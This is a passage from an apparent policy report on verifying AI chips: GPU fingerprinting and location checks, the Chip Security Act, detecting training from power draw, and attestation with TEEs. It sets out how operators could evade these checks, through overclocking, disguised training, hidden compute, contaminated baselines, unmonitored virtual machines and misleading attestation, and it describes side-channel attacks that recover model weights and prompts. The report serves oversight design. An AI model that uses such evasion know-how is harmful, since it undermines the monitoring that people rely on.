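Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its small manufacturing differences, which are harder for a thief to copy from it than a cryptographic key is. Their method works on graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip Nvidia makes. A GPU contains many processing units that run in parallel. A program makes these units race to read and increase a shared counter over many rounds. The order in which they reach the counter differs slightly from one GPU to the next, and the program records this order as the GPU's fingerprint.

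An operator could save a fixed fingerprint and send it again after moving the chip, so the program starts from a number called a seed, which changes the delays and determines which parts of the chip are used. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer runs the program with many secret seeds and stores the resulting fingerprints. Later, a landmark server sends one unused seed, times the reply and compares the fingerprint with the one stored for that seed.

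The researchers tested 24 rented Nvidia H200s, running each of two seeds ten times on each GPU, for 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to match the other two. They identified the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time from a single run, and every time when they took the better match from two runs (95 percent confidence interval, 98.5 to 100 percent). In another test on eight GPUs, 16 different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

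These results show that the program can tell a couple of dozen GPUs apart when nobody is trying to cheat. Real fleets contain hundreds of thousands of chips, and Tee and Happel expect to need more runs per chip as the number grows. They have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives transport, temperature changes and years of use, or that an attacker can't simulate a chip well enough to predict its answers.

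Timing is a serious problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a signal travelling at the speed of light needs only 17.3 milliseconds, or 0.6 percent of that, to go from Singapore to Hong Kong and back. A smuggler who made the program run 1 percent faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 4,350 km and back. Tee and Happel recognise the general danger and name overclocking, or running a chip above its rated speed, as one way to exploit it. Without a much faster or more predictable program, fingerprints look more useful for confirming a chip's identity during an inspection than for measuring its distance.

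### What it would cost and who should run it

The most complete recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET judges methods by whether a verifier can trust the result, how accurate and secure they are, and how easily the verifier can repeat them. It prefers pings, with physical inspections to follow up anything suspicious. It considers this combination more robust than other electronic location methods, inventory software, and video or mail-in inspections, and expects pings to become better value than site visits as the number of chips grows.

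However, CSET is less enthusiastic than Avellar and Grunewald, who rate pings as both highly effective and non-invasive. It finds "significant shortcomings" that it thinks policymakers have largely overlooked. In its view, location checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, a more modest benefit than preventing smuggling.

The technical costs look small. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the new firmware (the basic software built into the chip) would cost under $1 million, and that 100 to 500 landmark servers, at about $25,000 each, would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest server figure, spread over 100,000 chips, is $125 per chip per year, for hardware that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. But these estimates leave out the registry and the people who would investigate chips that don't respond, and CSET calls the overall cost feasible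 but "non-trivial". BIS is already short of money. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the whole agency in the 2027 fiscal year, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would cover the shortfall.

Who operates the landmark servers matters as much for the risk of abuse as for cost. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip makers set them up. CSET recommends a third party certified by BIS instead, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip maker would be reporting on its own customers, and it could lose sales with each report. CSET also wants a single body to track where every chip should be, even after several resales, so that a dishonest owner cannot hide a missing chip by not reporting it.

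A third-party operator could keep detailed location records from both the manufacturer and the government and share only the failed checks. Whether it could do so would depend on its contract and the law. BIS could withdraw the certificate of an operator that refused to share more, so the operator would be more independent of Nvidia than of the US government.

CSET recommends that companies first choose their own methods of verifying chip location, so that industry can test several. BIS would then decide whether to make any of them mandatory.

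### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering location checks since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. Eight representatives from both parties introduced a House version, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill covers high-performance AI chips in two export-control categories, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. It would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Supporters said the technology for location checks already existed. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google was tracking the location of AI chips in its own data centres.

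The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed an amended version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, where the original bill allowed six months. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could be a ping, site inspections, or statements from the company. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" inspections, when only random or short-notice visits would stop an owner from preparing for them. Rehman has no legal training, but the Super Micro case supports the point.

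The bill also has a clause, important to critics of compute governance, that says the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as kill switches or geofencing. Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction*, a page by campaigners for the bill, says that the law "explicitly forbids these mechanisms", but the clause they quote only prevents Commerce from using this law to demand a kill switch. It does not stop a manufacturer from adding one or a later Congress from requiring one.

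Industry groups opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025 several told the House committee that its tracking requirements were "burdensome" and asked for a technical review first. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Hoefer argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking would create new security weaknesses and burden trusted American firms while doing little to stop smuggling. Hoefer would rather vet customers, supervise resellers and monitor cloud infrastructure more closely. Those measures might catch remote users, whom a location check misses, but monitoring the cloud could easily reveal more about customers than the location check does.

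Nvidia published its position, with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware.", after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips. Its main worry was that foreign customers would stop trusting them. A location check needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, so the slogan does not rebut the case for location checks. The worry about trust is more reasonable, because a foreign buyer who accepts location firmware from an American company also has to trust whatever that company puts in the next update.

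In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The software could indicate which country a chip was in, but Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether it could prevent smuggling. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia's location technology estimates distance from the delay in reaching servers. Nvidia runs those servers itself, which creates the conflict of interest CSET wants to avoid. Fleet Intelligence also monitors the machines' health and verifies their integrity, which is more than a minimal location check would do. Nvidia has released the software as open source, so customers can inspect the code.

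Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says that Nvidia was more confident in private. In an interview published by MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026, he said the company's representatives had reacted to the proposed safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), he added that they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster's account gives only one side of a legislative dispute, but the company's next step made it more believable.

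On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would make the Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. This makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, though a tool that works for cooperative customers may still fail against a smuggler with access to a laboratory. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Bloomberg's reporters saw a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

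Nvidia was under heavy pressure at the time. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reported that in early December 2026, after 11 hours of questioning in Congress, Huang admitted that some had ended up in China.

For some customers, a location check may be the less intrusive option. The November 2026 rules on remote access also require licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a reseller with customers in Malaysia says that honest buyers there now face a new layer of compliance, and that the firm would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. Brass and Aarne made the same argument two years earlier, that governments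 have less reason to restrict whole countries if exporters can show where individual chips are.

By 5 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. In November lawmakers were considering it and two other chip bills for the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Senator Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

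Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and would have the licence checked before the chip could connect. The licence issuer could then stop a chip from working by refusing to renew its licence, which is close to the kill switch that the Chip Security Act avoids requiring.

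## Recognising training runs from power draw and hardware counters

Location checks don't show whether a chip is being used to train a forbidden model. Most compute thresholds apply to training, so an overseer who has found a large cluster needs to know whether its owner is training a model or running a finished one. The chips' power draw can help distinguish the two, and an inspector can measure it without reading any code or data.

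### The rhythm of training

Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chips work out how much each of the model's weights contributed to the errors. A part of the program called the optimiser then adjusts the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a page of text takes about three times as many operations as running a finished model on it. Training also draws power unevenly. In a large run, all the chips calculate at once and then exchange their results before the next cycle can begin. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which this cycle repeats about once a second. Calculation fills 55 to 80 percent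 of each cycle, and power falls by about 30 percent during the exchange. Because thousands of chips do this in step, the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them. Grid operators already treat these swings as an engineering problem.

A busy inference service usually has no such regular pattern, because requests of different lengths arrive at random and the software constantly adds new ones to the batch and removes finished ones.

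### Three tests of the idea

Nvidia's chips already keep counters of their activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of them once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs covered 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 inference workloads and 19 others, such as cryptocurrency mining and video rendering, though a table in the paper lists only 16 others. They then trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of hundreds of simple decision trees, to tell training from everything else. It was right 98.2 percent of the time and wrongly labelled 3.06 percent of the non-training recordings as training.

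Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and used no hardware counters. They took 930 five-second recordings, at 10 million readings per second, from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, when the chip draws less current than in the forward and backward passes because memory speed limits the step.

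An inspector is more likely to have access to the cable that feeds a building than to the cables inside each server. Kimpson and colleagues therefore simulated the power draw of a whole data centre and looked for the once-a-second beat. The beat drifts, because one overheated chip or congested link slows the entire run, and this drift defeats a test tuned to a single frequency. They borrowed a solution from sonar. Their program cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second slices, measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each slice, and finds the path through the slices with the highest score:

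score = average strength along the path − a penalty for each jump in frequency

A real beat drifts slowly and keeps a high score, while random fluctuations make the path jump around, which lowers the score. With the threshold set so that 1 percent of recordings without a training run exceed it, the program detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. The program needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second.

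In April 2026 Ansari could find no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power draw, so this evidence is very new. None of the studies tested a real frontier cluster. Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight GPUs together, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested one. The third study simulated its facility, and the researchers had to build their own model of inference, which they did not check against measured power.

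### Counters or meters

Hardware counters cost almost nothing, exist on every recent Nvidia GPU and provide several signals at once. But software reports the readings, so whoever controls that software can fabricate them or replay old ones from a permitted job.

Whether an investigator can trust power and counter readings depends on who is under suspicion. A cloud company that wants to know whether a customer is secretly training a model controls the host machine, so it can trust its own readings. A regulator or foreign inspector who suspects the cloud company cannot trust them, because the company controls the machine. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections the inspector would need: a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, a signature on the readings from a key in the hardware, and proof that nobody has altered the monitoring program. All three require new work on the chip or its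 firmware.

An external meter avoids the problem because the inspector owns it. Inspectors could clamp one onto the input cable of an existing data centre and seal it against tampering. They would need access to the site and probably a continuing presence there, which makes meters more intrusive to install than counters. But a meter cannot switch a chip off, and a country that leaves an agreement can remove it more easily than most other forms of monitoring.

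The two methods also work well together. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's counters with readings from a smart plug at the wall. Some disguised training runs did not look like training on the counters, but they made the rest of the computer draw 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary jobs.

Neither kind of reading is a good measure of how much computing took place. A meter records a total:

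power = operations per second × energy per operation + overhead

The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format and the data, and a power meter cannot detect either. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that this energy varied about 25-fold on an Nvidia A100. Even assuming the inspector knew the format of the declared work, they could hide extra work equal to 41 percent of the chip's capacity without raising the total power above what honest work might draw. Their calculation could not rule out hidden work of up to 116 percent, a figure that can exceed 100 because the chip performs more operations per second in simpler formats. The limit falls to 5.9 percent if the inspector can rerun the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed and makes several further assumptions, but there is not yet a deployable way to confirm the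 clock speed. A meter might therefore reveal that someone is training a model, but it could not show whether the run had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. It would also flag small training runs that the rules allow.

### When the operator hides the training

All three teams also disguised training as other work.

| Study | Detection of disguised training | Cost of the disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 43–87% for the hardest disguises if new to the classifier; 100% once it had learned them | Not measured |
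| Gargiulo and Kulp | At least 99% for three of four disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 28–69% of training speed |
| Kimpson and colleagues (simulated facility) | As low as 27% in a five-minute window; at least 87% over a day | 93–267% more compute |

The hardest disguises to detect in the first study came from an attacker who had a copy of the classifier. Some evaded the classifier up to 94 percent of the time until the researchers retrained it. An inspectorate would have to guard its classifier closely and keep updating it, but it could not retrain on a disguise it had not discovered.

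Cost may deter a company more than a government. At the rental price used earlier for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 93 percent more compute raises the bill from $520 million to about $1 billion, which a government might pay if it considered the model vital to its security. The 93 percent figure comes from a model with only 30 million parameters, and the researchers do not know whether it holds for frontier models.

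The 87 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks. It is an average over 200 simulated runs, and nearly all of the runs that escaped detection would still have escaped if watched for longer. An operator who knew the detector could try to make every run resemble those. The simulation also leaves out training in which the chips do not work in step, and batteries large enough to smooth out the swings in power draw. Data centres may install such batteries for the sake of the grid, not to hide anything. The inspector would then have to put the meter between the batteries and the chips.

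### How many innocent clusters a 1 percent error would flag

A false-alarm rate of 1 percent sounds low, but nearly all clusters are likely to be innocent. Suppose an inspectorate tests 1,000 clusters once each, and five of them are hiding a training run. At the rates in the facility study, it would flag 4.8 of the five on average, along with 1 percent of the other 995, or about ten innocent clusters. The share of flags that are correct is:

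(5 × 0.96) ÷ (5 × 0.96 + 995 × 0.01) = 4.8 ÷ 14.75 ≈ 33 percent

| Clusters hiding training, out of 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 9.5 | 83% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 10 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.96 | 10 | 9% |

With the 3.06 percent rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, about 30 innocent clusters would be flagged instead of ten.

Continuous monitoring would produce about three false alarms a day for an innocent cluster, because a day contains 288 five-minute windows. If the alarms occurred at random, only one innocent cluster in 18 would go a day without one.

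Kimpson and colleagues deal with this by adding up evidence across windows before raising an alarm. For each window, they calculate p, the share of innocent windows that would score at least as high, and multiply a running total by 1 ÷ (2√p). A score that only 1 percent of innocent windows reach multiplies the total by 5. A typical innocent score, with p at one half, multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, which would take five of the 1 percent scores in a row. In 2,000 simulated days without hidden training, the alarm sounded three times. If inspectors restarted the test every morning, 1,000 clusters would produce one or two false alarms a day, which a modest staff could investigate.

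This works only if false alarms are random, but some innocent workloads have a regular rhythm. In a separate test, the researchers simulated an inference service with a steady rhythm of requests, a non-AI program with a similar cycle, and a chip's power-management system. Their classifiers labelled all three as training every time. Longer observation makes this mistake worse, because evidence accumulates against an innocent operator just as it would against a guilty one. Inspectors could keep a list of known innocent rhythms at each site, but a dishonest operator could exploit the exemptions.

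A higher false-alarm rate therefore also means less privacy. Each flag gives the inspectorate a reason to ask for something more revealing, such as logs or a visit, and most of the operators it asks may have done nothing wrong.

### What the signal gives away

Researchers have for years used physical signals to steal secrets from AI systems. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) held a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable. From the signal, they worked out the type, size and order of the layers in the network the GPU was running, including for networks with about a hundred layers. Companies often treat such designs as trade secrets. But the signal depended on the kind of operation, not on the values in the data, so it did not expose what users had typed.

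Faster instruments can also expose a model's weights and the text it processes. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, placed an electromagnetic probe directly over the processor of a Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer, while it ran a small language model. With 97.2 percent accuracy, they identified which of 50 chosen sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "HIV", the model was producing. They could also recover the general meaning of users' prompts. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes attacks that extract a model's weights from power readings. *Kraken* (2026) reports the first demonstration that a language model on a GPU leaks a signal detectable at a distance, although detecting leakage is much easier than reading a conversation from it.

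These attacks depend on fast readings taken close to the chip. Alhalawani and colleagues took 11.25 million readings in the 22.5 milliseconds the computer spent choosing a word, or 500 million a second. A meter that takes two readings a second could not be used to recover words in the same way, because it would usually take none in that time. If it measured a whole building, it would also add together the power of thousands of chips working on different things.

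Inspectors could still learn from the readings when a company starts and stops training, and how hard its data centre is working. The length of the training cycle depends partly on model size, batch size and the hardware, so a rival who obtained the readings might learn a little about the design. A sealed computer that received the readings and released only a verdict, like the single-bit checker described earlier, would reduce this risk.

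A meter that takes readings too slowly will miss many training runs. In the simulation, the detection rate fell to 33 percent at one reading a second, and to 32 percent when the meter averaged over a full second. The best compromise between privacy and detection is probably a meter with a built-in filter that blocks faster signals. It would need about 3.4 readings a second, because the filter also removes some traces of training that a simpler meter picks up by accident. This protects operators better than a fast meter whose owner promises to delete most of the data, because nobody can recover data the meter never recorded.

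Inspectors don't need the fastest equipment, even when they measure close to the chip. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced their sampling rate 256-fold, to 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only from 96.6 to 94.6 percent. But the reduced rate is still 19,000 times faster than the building meter's, and the probe sits on a single chip's cables, as in the attack by Maia and colleagues.

### When inference looks like training

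This approach assumes that training and inference remain different, but they already overlap on simple measures. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 inference set-ups on an H100, and in 35 percent of them the number of operations the chip performed per byte moved fell within the range for training. A classifier therefore has to rely on how the signals change over time.

Processing long prompts is the inference work that is hardest to distinguish from training. A model processes all the words of a prompt together, which keeps the chip as busy as the forward pass of training does. Some companies now dedicate servers to prompt processing, and under steady load these may show a regular rhythm. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to new recordings. The classifier hardened against disguised training labelled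 every recording of prompt processing as training. The ordinary version mislabelled only 2.4 percent of them but completely missed one kind of disguised training.

Reinforcement learning makes training and inference even harder to distinguish, because the model generates many answers (inference) and is then updated on the best of them (training). None of these studies reports a separate result for it. Meter readings also cannot show whether training achieved anything. Kimpson and colleagues found that a program that ran every training step and then discarded the result looked exactly like real training.

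Kimpson's newest experiment therefore tests whether a chip is doing the work its operator declared, rather than whether it is training, an approach that Scher and Thiergart described in 2024. The inspector first records the chip's current while it does permitted work, and later looks for departures from those recordings. On one H200, the system detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within three seconds, although it was not given any examples of training beforehand. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for most of that time and did declared inference for less than half an hour, so the experiment provides little evidence about the false-alarm rate on a busy server.

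The system uses one set of recordings to learn what permitted work looks like and another to decide how large a departure should set off the alarm. When Kimpson left idle time and prompt-reading out of the first set but kept idle time in the second, the system missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms. A dishonest operator could cause the same failure by contaminating the recordings. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording sessions and regularly run known training to check that the alarm still works. They would also need recordings from several days, because the system, when given recordings from only one day, flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days.

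Declaring work also reduces privacy. The operator must tell the inspector about every kind of job it runs, including jobs unrelated to AI, because the system raises an alarm for anything undeclared. That may be acceptable for a data centre that serves a few models from one company, but a public cloud with thousands of customers could hardly list all their work in advance. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which obliges the inspectors to investigate but does not show that anyone has broken the agreement.

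## Chips that attest to their own software

An inspector can't rely on a chip's counters or a list of declared jobs if the operator can alter the program that produces them. Attestation addresses this by having the chip sign a statement about its identity and the software it has loaded. A verifier then checks the statement remotely. Cloud companies already rent out machines that can do this, so a regulator could begin with existing products.

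### From a fused key to a signed report

Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, describe the usual procedure. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, explains the hardware underneath it. There are four steps:

1. During production, the manufacturer burns a different secret key into each chip. It also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the chip's public key belongs to genuine hardware.
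2. When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. The layers are the firmware, the bootloader (which finds and starts the operating system), the operating system and finally the application.
3. The verifier sends a new random number, as in a location check, and the chip replies with a signed report that contains the number, the hashes and the firmware versions.
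4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the values it expects.

The chip combines the hashes in a protected register, which software can add to but cannot set directly:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next layer)

Suppose an operator replaces a monitoring program with a version that halves every count. The program's hash changes, and so does every later value in the register. To hide the swap, the operator would have to find additional software that brings the register back to the expected value, which is practically impossible with a secure hash function.

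The owner of a model can encrypt it and set up a key server that releases the decryption key only to machines with a satisfactory attestation report. Attestation doesn't stop a machine from running altered software, but without the key that machine can't decrypt the model.

### Sealing the work off from the operator

An attestation report describes the machine as it was at start-up, but the operator might still read or change the contents of its memory afterwards. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and keeps the key in a register that no software can read. The operator's own software still allocates memory to each job, but it can read only encrypted data there. However, it can detect when and how often the job uses memory, which sometimes reveals secrets.

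Early TEEs could hold only small, specially written programs. Newer ones can hold a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so developers can run existing software in them with few changes.

AI models run mainly on GPUs, which have their own memory. Nvidia extended the protection to GPUs with the H100, and calls it confidential computing. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of how the system works. The GPU starts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A security processor inside the GPU, the only part that can read the fused key, produces the attestation report. The TEE on the main processor checks the report and agrees on encryption keys with the GPU, and the two then encrypt everything they send each other. The GPU has to decrypt the data to compute with it, so the model and the user's text are unencrypted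 in its memory, behind hardware barriers.

A GPU cannot provide this protection alone. The virtual machine on the main processor holds all the code and data before the GPU receives them, and it can configure the GPU, so anyone who breaks into that virtual machine also defeats the GPU's protection.

### The cost in speed

The protection would be of little use to a regulator if it made AI much more expensive to run. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) used one machine with eight B200s to run the same jobs with confidential computing on and off.

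| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with adapted software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, well configured | About 3% |
| Inference on one GPU, with software as shipped | About 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, in an 8-bit number format | 24% |

The GPU does arithmetic as fast as before, but communication is slower. Each command from the main processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. One popular inference program sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which lengthened the step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Engineers can remove most of this delay by sending the commands in one bundle. Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs constantly exchange results, and encryption reduces the capacity of the links between them by 10 to 18 percent.

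A slowdown of 10 to 13 percent would add $52–68 million to the cost of the $520 million training run priced earlier, assuming the figure holds for a large cluster. Nobody has shown that it does. Frontier training connects thousands of machines, and confidential computing blocks the direct route from a GPU's memory to the network. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the effect of this. They work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they report the slow configurations as fully as the fast ones. They measured only speed and assumed that the security works.

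Confidential computing also limits the monitoring described in the previous section. Nvidia switches off detailed performance measurements in this mode because precise timings could reveal the data the TEE protects. Coarser readings, such as power and overall utilisation, remain available.

### Attesting to a single property

A normal attestation report shows the verifier only which chip produced it, what firmware the chip has and the hash of its software. It doesn't reveal any of the model's weights, training data or conversations with users.

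The hash in a chip's report identifies the software the machine is running, but it is useful only to someone who knows what that software does. If the code is public, anyone can study it and compute the expected hash. If it is a company's secret training code, the regulator has to inspect it at the start and after every update.

Property attestation avoids this by reporting whether the software or data has some agreed property. A trusted authority examines each candidate program or dataset and lists the hashes of those that qualify. The verifier then checks whether the reported hash is on the list. For example, an independent laboratory could review a company's code under a confidentiality agreement, and the regulator would need only the list. The regulator learns less about the code but depends on the laboratory's honesty and skill.

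In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built such a system for large language models. It runs a task inside a TEE, hashes the task's program, inputs and outputs, and signs the hashes. A developer could use it to show that the model with a given hash achieved a given score on a named safety test, without handing over the model.

A large training dataset doesn't fit in the TEE's memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk that the operator controls, and the training program reads records from it in random order. An ordinary hash would give a different result for each order, so the researchers used one that combines a contribution from each record and gives the same result for the same records in any order. If the operator alters a record on the disk, the result no longer matches.

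The prototype ran on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. Common operations took less than 11 percent longer than under ordinary confidential computing, which already includes the overhead of encryption. The researchers also used an automated prover to confirm that the protocol is secure, assuming that the hardware works as its makers describe.

### A hypothetical report of compute used

No AI chip yet produces a trustworthy count of the operations in a training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the parts such a count would need: a meter on each chip, a trusted execution environment (TEE) to collect the readings, and a key in the chip to sign them.

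Suppose a company has 10,000 B200s and must notify the regulator of any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. At 30 percent of peak speed, its chips perform the following work in June.

| Job | Chips | FLOP in June |
|---|---|---|
| Training run A | 4,000 | 7.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Training run B | 3,000 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Inference | 3,000 | 5.2 × 10²⁴ |

At the end of the month, every chip signs its count and the hash of the software that did the work. A program in a TEE collects these records and checks them against the list of the company's chips to confirm that none is missing. It adds up the operations for each job and compares the totals with the threshold. The regulator receives one signed statement, "no training run has passed 10²⁵ FLOP", with the hash of the program that produced it. The regulator does not learn that there were two runs, how large they were or how much inference the company sold.

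If run A continues at the same pace, it will pass the threshold on 13 July. The company might try to avoid this by ending the job on 30 June and starting another from the same weights. The program therefore has to record a hash of the weights at the start and end of every job, much as PAL\*M records inputs and outputs. When a job's starting hash matches an earlier job's ending hash, the program carries the earlier total forward. If someone alters the weights between jobs, the starting hash won't match any earlier job's, and the program should flag the run instead of starting its count from zero.

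The company could also leave some work out of its reports. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer may report selectively or divide a run among several data centres and cloud companies. Counting all the chips in one building does not solve this, and neither does an accurate report from one virtual machine. Gloria Z points out that the operator could start a second, unmonitored virtual machine beside the attested one. The two are isolated from each other, so a report from one gives no information about the other.

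Even a small gap would matter. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and it hides 1 percent of its capacity:

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (100 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

The hidden share could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under four months. That is the strict threshold in a treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that supports tight limits on AI. The same share would need more than 30 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so attested accounting is much better suited to high thresholds than to low ones. The accounting would also need meters that count all of a chip's work, whichever virtual machine requests it.

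### Private AI services

Some companies already use TEEs to prevent themselves from reading users' data. Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil have published similar designs for private AI services. The user's app asks the server for an attestation report and checks that the server is running approved software. If it is, the app sends the user's question, encrypted so that only the TEE can read it. The check is useful only if the company also lets outsiders examine the approved software, or at least keeps a public log of every version.

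Gloria Z, who wrote as a fellow of MIRI's governance programme, argues that an auditor could make the same check as the app. The approved software might include a safety filter, a check on who may use the model, and a log of the compute used. The auditor would confirm that all three were in place without reading any conversations. Citizens' groups could likewise check that a government's AI service was not storing what people told it.

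This is a good answer to the claim that preventing misuse requires reading everyone's messages, and companies are paying to develop the technology for their own reasons. But encryption that keeps a cloud company from reading customers' conversations also keeps it from noticing dangerous ones, so the safety filter has to be inside the TEE from the start. The auditor also has to trust whoever wrote the filter. Companies design these services to withstand a dishonest employee or cloud provider, and they have little commercial reason to pay for protection against a foreign government.

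The existing services also show that a correct attestation can still mislead. An audit of WhatsApp's design by the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised settings that affect the software but that its hash might not cover. An operator could use such a setting to turn off the approved program's log without changing the program. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes another weakness, which also affects WhatsApp. The user's app can verify one server but send its data to another, because the attestation report identifies the software and not the machine at the other end of the connection. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw matters more to users, who send secrets to the server, than to a regulator who only receives signed totals.

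### Trusting the manufacturer

With attestation, the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of its operator. Anyone who obtains a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can sign a report for any software without having the chip. The Chinese government would have to believe that Nvidia, Intel and AMD had never given such a key to an American agency. The US government would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip.

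Outsiders can't settle the question by inspecting the hardware. Even Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to reconstruct Nvidia's system from patents, open-source drivers and intercepted messages between components. They found that Nvidia attributed attestation to one security processor in a talk and to another in its patents. The discrepancy probably doesn't affect security, but it shows how little Nvidia has published. Gloria Z considers this lack of auditability the biggest obstacle to using TEEs in AI governance.

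Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, and manufacturers have put some open designs into commercial products. Anyone can examine such a design for flaws and backdoors, but inspectors would still have to take sample chips apart to check that the factory followed it. Designers could also require each attestation report to be signed with keys from several manufacturers, so that no single company could forge one.

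As with the single-bit checker, a chip can attest accurately to harmful software, such as a program that searches users' messages for criticism of the government. Publishing the code makes such a program easier to discover, provided that anyone can compile the code and get the hash in the report. Many companies' build processes don't produce exactly the same file twice, so outsiders have to trust whoever compiled the code.

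### What vendors exclude

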